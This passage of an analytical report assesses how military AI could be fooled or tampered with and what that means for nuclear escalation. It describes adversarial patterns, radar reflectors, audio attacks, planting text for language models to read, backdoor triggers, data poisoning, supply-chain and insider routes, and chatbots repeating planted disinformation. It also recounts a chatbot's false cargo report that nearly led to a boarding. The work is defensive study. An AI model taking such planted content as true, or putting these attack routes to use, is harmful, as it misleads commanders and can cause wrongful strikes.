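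In the field trial, the team fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a remote site while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the three detection models they wanted to fool, and in digital tests the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they caused errors at about 100 feet, where the models might detect one vehicle as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the patterns and they had no effect. Military surveillance often takes place from much farther away, and the team estimated that a pattern would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which is possible at a fixed site but not on a missile truck.

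A pattern on a moving vehicle must also fool the software repeatedly, because video supplies about 30 pictures a second. Even a pattern that worked on 99 per cent of them would fail about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track the vehicle. That calculation treats each picture as an independent chance to fail, but successive pictures are nearly identical. A pattern that fools a model in one will probably fool it in the next, so the failures could be much further apart. Woo and Lee's later photographs also show that a roof pattern can lower a detector's confidence outside the laboratory, although whoever uses the pattern still cannot choose how high the other side's drone flies.

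The team considered using corner reflectors against radar. These three-sided metal objects return so much of the signal that they appear as bright spots. In a simulation, adding a foot-wide reflector to each vehicle lowered a model's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56. The bright spots would also draw attention to whatever the enemy wanted to hide. Transmitting false signals into the radar might work better, but that could fool human analysts too, so it exploits a weakness that radar has even without AI.

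Crude methods disrupted speaker recognition more than a sophisticated attack did. A model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time on average. An attack that adds imperceptible noise lowered this to 70 per cent, while ordinary static lowered it to 56. Reducing the number of sound measurements per second lowered it to 32, and a cut of only a tenth seriously reduced accuracy without listeners noticing. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed to fool transcription software. But that attack also stopped working when the team transmitted the recording by radio. Zhang and colleagues noted that newer attacks did work over the air, though typically in quiet rooms, and warned that such attacks might be approaching military usefulness.

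The study treats combining sensors as a strong defence if engineers do it properly, because an enemy that fools one sensor still has to fool the others. It uses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as a warning. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time. Two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her, so a majority vote would also have failed. The same conditions can cause more than one sensor to fail, which makes any estimate that treats their errors as independent less reliable.

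### What has changed since 2022

The RAND team studied only missed objects and left decoys for later work. Decoys may matter more for deterrence, because a false report of launchers could push a frightened government towards striking first. An attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the AI model to build a convincing decoy, because a dummy that looks like a launcher to people will probably look like one to software.

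The study also predates the military use of large language models, which removes some of the physical obstacles it found. An attacker only has to plant text in something the model will read, such as a public website, and the text doesn't lose its effect with distance as a printed pattern does.

The military's use of commercial AI models has made its systems easier for attackers to study. In the RAND experiment, an attacker without access to the real model had to train a substitute. GenAI.mil runs on versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, so an opponent can practise on the versions that anyone can buy. Practising on these is still less useful than testing the real system, because the military may add its own instructions, filters and data.

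Saltini (2024) is much more pessimistic than RAND in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network. She argues that AI makes military systems highly vulnerable in ways that older platforms are not. Attacking a model often takes less expertise and money than building one, so small states and even non-state groups might manage it. She also describes how cyber attacks could lead to nuclear use without a false warning. Hackers could set off failures across a highly networked conventional force, and a state that could no longer defend itself by other means might turn to a limited nuclear strike.

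Saltini reports no tests of her own, but her argument covers data poisoning and stolen data, which the RAND team mostly did not test. Her claim that attacks are cheap is most convincing for an attacker who already has access, while RAND's claim that they are impractical applies mainly to an attacker without it.

An attacker with access may not need a specialised attack on the model. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), attacking the software and equipment around a model is often more practical than calculating an input that will fool it. Deleting the six trucks from a database would be easier than designing a pattern that hides them from every camera. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of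 defence against probably most attacks on AI. How hard military AI is to reach therefore depends largely on how well armed forces protect their ordinary networks.

### What the auditors found

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees tests of whether weapons work under combat-like conditions, to cut its staff and drop any function that the law did not require. The newest audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), examines the effects of that order. It was written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", including oversight of programmes on a faster route to service.

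DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 puts 265 systems on the office's oversight list in September of that year. Legis1 gives 173 for 2025, about a third fewer. Some systems left the list because testing had finished or the programme had ended, others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that the remaining staff were responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this.

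DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for significant investment in test facilities that can imitate threats using AI and other new technology. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would keep working under cyberattack. Testers may know even less about newer AI tools. The report's section on Pentagon-wide programmes has no entry for Maven, which was not yet a programme of record in the period covered.

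The earlier audits describe similar gaps. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 of the Pentagon's business computing programmes. Two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, and four had no plan to adopt "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they have logged in. These programmes are not weapons, but an intruder might learn a good deal about an armed force from its business records.

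Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and cyber threats. The office also described testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. AI makes testing harder because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. The Pentagon's developmental testers say in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that suitable methods are still emerging.

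HSToday's *GAO Defense Dept Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon Systems* describes the oldest of these audits and the most specific about break-ins, GAO's 2018 review of tests of weapons still in development. Test teams took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the Pentagon knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses because it had not tested every programme or imitated every kind of threat.

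The 2018 results are eight years old and are weak evidence about current systems, which may have better passwords and encryption. The newer audits show only that fewer people are checking military networks, not that the networks are easy to enter. Much of the detail is also classified, including DOT&E's yearly assessment of missile defence, and a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an enemy. There appears to be no public record of a test team trying to break into Maven or alter its output, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a test took place or how it turned out.

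### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has started a programme to attack military AI under more realistic conditions. According to its web page, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (SABER), researchers have not demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to build an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in use.

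DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan for a red team to target a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser sensor, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team will include both hackers and specialists in deceptive physical objects, and it must consider its effects on several sensors at once. Organisers will give it different amounts of information about the targets to measure how much each level of access helps.

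This design addresses two limits of the RAND study, which excluded hacking and used Jeep patterns designed with complete knowledge of the models. The public documents describe the plan but give no success rates. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* says that SABER concentrates on autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years. SABER's results should therefore help show how easily an enemy can fool object-recognition software. They will be less useful for judging whether an enemy could mislead an analyst through a false summary or a corrupted database.

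### Routes of access

An opponent who wants a headquarters to misjudge the six trucks can start with the suppliers of its AI system. The 2025 survey of supply-chain threats covers weaknesses in models, data, software, the computers that run the models, and hardware. Different organisations often supply these parts, and the armed force may have little control over how those organisations protect them.

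| Route | What an attacker could do | What an isolated network changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Mislabel launchers in training images, or alter software before delivery | Very little, because staff install the delivery themselves |
| Shared commercial model | Plant a flaw that reaches many customers at once | Prevents remote changes after installation, but not flaws already in the model |
| Cloud provider | Use an administrator's account to read or change stored data | Blocks access from the internet, but not misuse by authorised administrators |
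| Open data | Publish a staged video or a false report | Very little, if staff or software copy the material in |
| Insider | Alter, copy or delete records with a valid account | Makes it harder to send stolen data out, but the insider already has access |

An isolated network has no direct connection to the internet, so an intruder abroad cannot log in with a stolen password, give malware new instructions or watch the results of an attack. Isolation also makes an attack harder to aim, because someone who poisons a training set cannot see whether the finished model has learned the false pattern and may not find out until a war.

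But an isolated intelligence network still has to take in photographs, reports and software updates, and an attacker may have tampered with any of them. A backdoor can work without a connection to its author. If the trigger is a shape painted on a truck, the victim's own drone will photograph the shape and deliver the image to the model. Isolation can also delay repairs, because staff have to check security updates and carry them into the network, and a known weakness may stay open in the meantime.

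Insiders become harder to rule out as the number of users grows. If each account had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into an opponent's hands in a given year, about ten of Maven's 100,000 users would lose their accounts this way each year. Most of those accounts would probably let an intruder see the operational picture but not change the model, so the risk depends more on how many people can edit shared data than on the total number of users. The military has not published how many people can edit that data.

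Shared suppliers also create a problem specific to crises. If a commercial model turns out to contain a backdoor, its military and civilian users all have to stop trusting it at the same time. An armed force with a second model from another company could switch to it, unless both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### AI on the attacker's side

Gaining access has rarely been enough to change the course of a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that states have almost always used cyber weapons for tactical purposes, although governments and theorists have long described them as strategic. He says this is because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complex rules on classified information, and find enough experts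 to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

Experience in Ukraine supports his premise. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) finds many cyber operations that were relevant to the fighting, most of them from the Russian invasion. None had systemic effects, and the operations were arguably less cost-effective than shells and missiles.

Sulmeyer expects AI agents to do the most to ease the shortage of experts, and thinks this will significantly increase the strategic potential of cyber operations. One early sign, cited by Kraprayoon and Ee in *When AI runs the operations*, is a campaign in which the attackers automated much of the work with AI. Anthropic attributed it in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Just Security describes a possible next stage in which one set of agents does the work of a whole organisation and attacks many defence contractors in parallel. That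 would matter for military AI because an attacker could search hundreds of small suppliers for the one with poor security. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, caution that nobody knows exactly what such agents will be able to do, or when.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures part of this ability on simulated networks. These tests can show that a model can link the steps of an attack together, but not how often it would succeed against a defended military network, which may run secret software on an unknown layout, with staff who watch for intruders and change the defences when they find one. Failure also has no consequences in a simulation. Suppose a model succeeded in 30 per cent of its attempts. An attacker who could keep trying would almost certainly succeed in the end. But if each failure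 carried an even chance that defenders would notice and shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success would be only about 46 per cent.

Defenders can use AI too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that it will help organisations find weaknesses and share warnings, but concludes that basic security will have to improve throughout society. Large armed forces may be able to afford these improvements more easily than the small companies that label their images.

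AI seems to ease the shortage of experts more than any other obstacle, but an attack on decision support requires more than expertise in hacking. To mislead a commander at a chosen moment, the attacker must predict how software, analysts and officers will respond to a false report, and more skilled hackers do not provide that knowledge. Even an intrusion that fails can contribute to escalation, however. If AI lets a state break into ten times as many systems without the state becoming much better at foreseeing the consequences, its rival will have more intrusions to discover in a crisis, and more occasions to mistake spying for preparation for war.

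## Recorded incidents: failures, false alarms and tampering

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

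### The Chinese cargo ship

The error began with intelligence about the ship's cargo list from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which closely follows CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help rewrite the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated it.

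Commanders treated the report as accurate. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they called off the operation before any action on the water and that the ship continued its voyage.

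This account comes entirely from CNN's anonymous sources. The many articles that repeated it are not independent confirmation, and some made it more dramatic. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* refers to "nuclear arms" on the ship, whereas CNN had reported components. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to its questions, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

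Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot either. Ynetnews reports that it could have been a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may matter less than it seems. These accounts describe a hallucination, which is plausible but false information produced by an AI system, and none of them alleges tampering. But the chatbot also read public material, and if an outsider had planted a false claim there, the resulting report might have looked the same.

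Several safeguards failed before one worked. The analyst missed the error, although TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks took place before the report circulated. The report apparently did not mention the chatbot, since officials learned of its role only when they looked into the matter. Disclosing any use of generative AI, as Shanahan proposes analysts do, would have given readers a reason to check sooner.

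The standard format made the problem worse. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who receive hundreds of reports use such cues to decide what to trust, because the format used to mean that a trained person had worked through the evidence, but software can now produce it without that work. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN found no single standard for verifying what the software produces.

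A person caught the error by reading the original intelligence, but it is unclear why anyone did so at that point. If a rule requires this check before every boarding, the check will probably catch the next error too, but if an officer acted on a hunch, it may not. The type of operation also helped, because a boarding takes time to organise and commanders can call it off until the last moment. They would have much less time to reconsider a missile strike on a launcher that is about to move.

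One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement about how China would have reacted. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, which it did not get, but there was no fighting. Although an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, the *Yinhe* case suggests that a false accusation about cargo can lead to nothing worse than a diplomatic quarrel.

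The 2026 case began at the second link of the five-link sequence that starts with access and ends with a rival's reaction, because there was no known attacker. Operators failed to notice the fault, and commanders made decisions they would not have made with accurate information. The sequence ended before China had anything to react to. One source told CNN that such hallucinations were not isolated, and veteran intelligence officials said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

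### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

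Commercial satellite images had shown for years that this was wrong. By about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated its entry.

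That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. GAO, the congressional audit office, judged in 2020 that it could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still makes MIDB the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists.

The New York Times found that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Yet commercial satellite photographs from 2018 indicate that images from early 2019 should have shown it. Either the official images were somewhat older, or people looked at them without recognising a school. New satellite pictures would fix a failure to collect data, but not a failure to interpret it.

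The military also had chances to catch the error. Aydogan relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which made sense for protecting American forces but left fixed buildings like the school until last. The Central Command unit responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

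Doctrine includes another check, target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target and any disagreement about it. Vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but a vetting team that consulted only MIDB would have found the same outdated label and not the 2019 remarks.

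Some accounts blame AI directly. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), a machine-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". But according to reporting from the Pentagon's inquiry, the missiles hit a building that the targeting database had listed for years, so the strike could have happened without software mistaking a school for a barracks. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that the Maven Smart System malfunctioned or chose the target independently.

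Officials familiar with the inquiry described a less direct role for Maven, telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff appeared to trust it too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true. If a system does not check the age of its data, it will not warn users when the data are old, so the lack of a warning is not evidence that a target is sound.

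The evidence for stale and unconnected data is fairly strong, since several news organisations reported it from people close to the inquiry. Overreliance on AI is a reported finding that the Pentagon has not published, and an AI recognition error has only been asserted. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States bore direct responsibility for the strike, and that Washington denies this.

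CNN's account and Bloomberg's also point to different remedies. If staff wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them, software that gives such warnings should help. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. But if commanders had warnings and ignored them, another warning may have little effect. Alerts that appear on a large share of a target list are easy to dismiss because they do not help staff find the one entry that matters.

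Targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target records with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon began a similar effort in June. This might have saved the school. It would also give an opponent a reason to edit public maps, for instance by labelling a barracks as a clinic. When the sources disagree, a person should therefore look at the site before anyone changes the record.

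Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the same weakness has affected American planning against North Korea, which has them. When relations deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets, and the critical ones took more than a year. A site listed as an ordinary depot might by then have held nuclear missiles. Bombing it in a conventional war could have started inadvertent escalation, even if no hacker had touched the database.

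### False warnings of nuclear attack

The best-known false alarms in nuclear warning are more than forty years old and involved no machine learning. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had run software that simulated such an attack, and its data had reached the live warning system. Missile crews received a preliminary alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane left without him on board.

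Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Afterwards, NORAD built a separate testing facility so that exercises would no longer run on the operational system.

The 1979 simulation was dangerous because it was designed to look like a real attack. Developers of AI decision support also need simulated crises, since real ones are rare, and exercise data could enter an operational database without a clear label. If software then merged the false reports into one picture, they would be consistent with each other. The stations' original data exposed the error in 1979, but such data are useful only if officers can access them without the same software.

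After news of this false alarm leaked, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote an angry letter to President Carter to protest about the danger. By then the alarm was over, and the two countries were at peace. The United States rejected his complaint.

On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles again, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens at other command posts did not show the same thing, and the warning sensors had detected nothing, so officers concluded that the alarm was false. The fault recurred three days later.

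Engineers traced the false alarm to a failed chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages over its communication lines, in the same format as attack warnings but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. Engineers changed the messages and added checks to detect such errors in transmission.

The 1980 error was easy to doubt because the numbers made no sense. A language model is more likely to make a consistent and well-written mistake, as in the Chinese ship case. The engineers' remedy, an error check, would not have helped there because it detects changes to a message in transit, not false information in the original.

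The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had confused the satellite's sensors.

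Machine-learning systems are prone to the same failure in unfamiliar conditions. Petrov's reasoning would be less useful against a deliberate deception, because an attacker who understood it would simulate several hundred missiles. The story also depends heavily on his own recollections. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

Officers in all three cases could check the alarm against something else, either another sensor or their own idea of what an attack would look like. They also had reasons to distrust their equipment. AI could make such checks easier by making more sensors available, but it could also be right so often that people stop doubting it.

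### Patriot and Viasat

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and nobody caught the error in time. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working, and the battery had limited contact with the wider network because some of its communications equipment had not arrived.

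The next day, a friendly Patriot radar targeted an American F-16 in error. The pilot's instruments showed that a radar was targeting him, and he fired a missile at it, as he would have at an enemy radar. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were ready.

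The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that friendly objects far outnumbered hostile ones. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear attacks because they are rare, but a Patriot crew has to act before anyone can telephone another station.

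A person was formally in charge of the Patriot battery throughout, so its errors show how little protection a human operator provides when the software is the only source of information and there is a minute to decide. The Patriot used programmed rules, so the errors are not evidence of how often a modern model would misclassify an aircraft.

The 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat cut users off from data without falsifying any. On 24 February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders used a badly configured remote-access device to enter the part of the network that managed customers' modems. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems by overwriting their memory. Users noticed the loss of connection at once. Viasat eventually shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

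Customers well outside Ukraine also lost service. In Germany, the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor them remotely, although the turbines kept running. The attack therefore affected countries that the attacker was not fighting, including NATO members, as Acton fears malware could. Their governments publicly attributed it to Russia on 10 May, 75 days later, and did not respond with force. Most crises would allow much less time for attribution, although governments may well have identified the attacker privately much sooner.

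Estimates of the military damage changed too. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications, and many people took this to mean the army had been cut off. He later explained that the army relied mainly on other links and used the satellite service as a backup. An AI system that receives drone video through only one satellite network would have no other link to use.

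Attackers are still interested in satellite terminals. Schuler writes that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to collect public information on the positions of US naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' terminals.

### Polluted sources

A military model can also make errors because the public information it uses is false. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network was publishing more than three million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the group suggested that they might be aimed at AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

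In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited Pravda sites as sources. The prompts included neutral questions, leading questions and requests for disinformation, so this rate may not apply to ordinary questions about Russia.

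Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the explanation later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly in answers on subjects that reliable sources had written little about. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence of successful grooming.

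The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so their figures are not directly comparable. Neither showed that Pravda articles had changed a model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just found. The network's motives are also uncertain, since it could equally be publishing in bulk to influence search engines.

The smaller estimate is only partly reassuring for military users, because reliable public information is often scarce on the subjects intelligence analysts have the most questions about, such as the movements of a missile brigade in a remote province. If an opponent wrote the only three articles about that brigade, there would be little other public information to contradict them. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises unclassified,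 public and commercially available data. The CIA's chief technology officer at the time knew the risks and compared generative models to a "crazy, drunk friend".

### Secrecy and the public record

Governments control most of the evidence about these incidents and are slow to release it. The investigator's report on Minab reached Central Command for review in April 2026. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported demands for its publication. Hegseth's advisers then told Pentagon staff they intended to hold it until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), citing The Atlantic, still reported no official cause.

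A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the work has been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.

Publishing a report may not settle the facts either. The Army's report on an Iranian drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait, an incident unrelated to AI, has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blank. In it, the Army concludes that it made "every effort" to prevent casualties, but some soldiers' sworn statements in the report describe shortcomings, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

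Secrecy also affects which kinds of incident become known. A near miss like the Chinese ship can leak because someone found the error and others were alarmed by it. If the boarding had gone ahead and turned up ordinary cargo, officials might have recorded an intelligence failure and never traced it to a chatbot. Errors that cause a visible disaster also attract investigators, but an AI summary that made a commander slightly too confident, with no obvious consequence, would probably leave no public trace.

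Deliberate tampering is even less likely to appear in the record. The victim has reasons to hide what it found, so that the intruder does not learn which defences worked, and the intruder has reason to keep quiet to preserve its access. In some cases neither the victim nor an outside investigator could tell the tampering from an ordinary fault. A short or empty list of confirmed attacks on military AI would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

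The bias can also exaggerate the danger. People who speak to journalists may oppose the rapid adoption of AI, and journalists are more likely to cover an operation that nearly began than intelligence reports that were accurate. Nobody has disclosed how many intelligence reports analysts now write with AI, so the Chinese ship incident could be one serious mistake in a hundred reports or one in a hundred thousand.

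## War games, surveys and simulated crises

None of the recorded incidents involved a nuclear-armed government that learned during a crisis that a rival could disable or deceive its systems. To study how leaders might react, researchers have put people, and more recently language models, into simulated crises. The experiment closest to that situation is a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran from 2018 to 2020. Their paper, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, examines whether a government that doubts its own nuclear command becomes more or less likely to strike first, a question that theory left open.

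### A war game about nuclear command

The game had 580 players in 115 teams, most with four to six members. They played at the US Naval War College, at universities such as Stanford and MIT, at a nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71 per cent were American, and more than half described themselves as senior professionals. Roughly one in six had nuclear expertise, and about as many had cyber expertise.

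Each team played the cabinet of Our State, a fictional country with nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State, an equally strong neighbour, stirs up an uprising in a border province called the Gray Region, claims the province and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Playing both crises took about three hours. In each crisis, the team chose from sixteen actions, among them diplomacy, air attack, nuclear alert and nuclear attack, and wrote a plan explaining its choices.

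The organisers randomly assigned teams to four conditions, in which they learned that they had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyberattack that would very probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to them.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
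|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the teams that had neither | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about five of the 24 teams with only an exploit (21 per cent) used them, as did about three of the 26 with both (11 per cent). If the exploit had made no difference, all eight teams that used nuclear weapons would have had it by chance only about four times in 1,000. The difference between the two groups is only two teams and could easily be due to chance.

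Fear of being hacked did not lead to early nuclear strikes. No team cited a cyber vulnerability in its plan as the reason for using nuclear weapons. Of the players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said that it had made them more restrained. But only 23 such teams played the second crisis, too few to rule out a substantial risk of nuclear use. Even if 12 per cent of all such teams would use nuclear weapons, a sample of 23 would include none of them about one time in 20.

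Players' confidence in cyberattacks was more dangerous. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce attacks, and all but four relied on a cyberattack against Other State's nuclear command. Nineteen combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons. One team planned to disable the command system, destroy the weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force Other State to surrender. Although the exploit and the vulnerability came with almost the same warnings about uncertainty, players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Some teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

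Vulnerability did have a slower effect. In response, some teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch and others planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack on the leadership's communications could not prevent retaliation. Both steps make an accidental launch more likely. The paper quotes the teams' plans but gives no count, so the game shows that experienced people will consider such steps, but not how often.

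### The missing opponent

Every team played against a script, and each crisis ended when the team handed in its plan. The game therefore covers what a government decides but not how its rival reacts.

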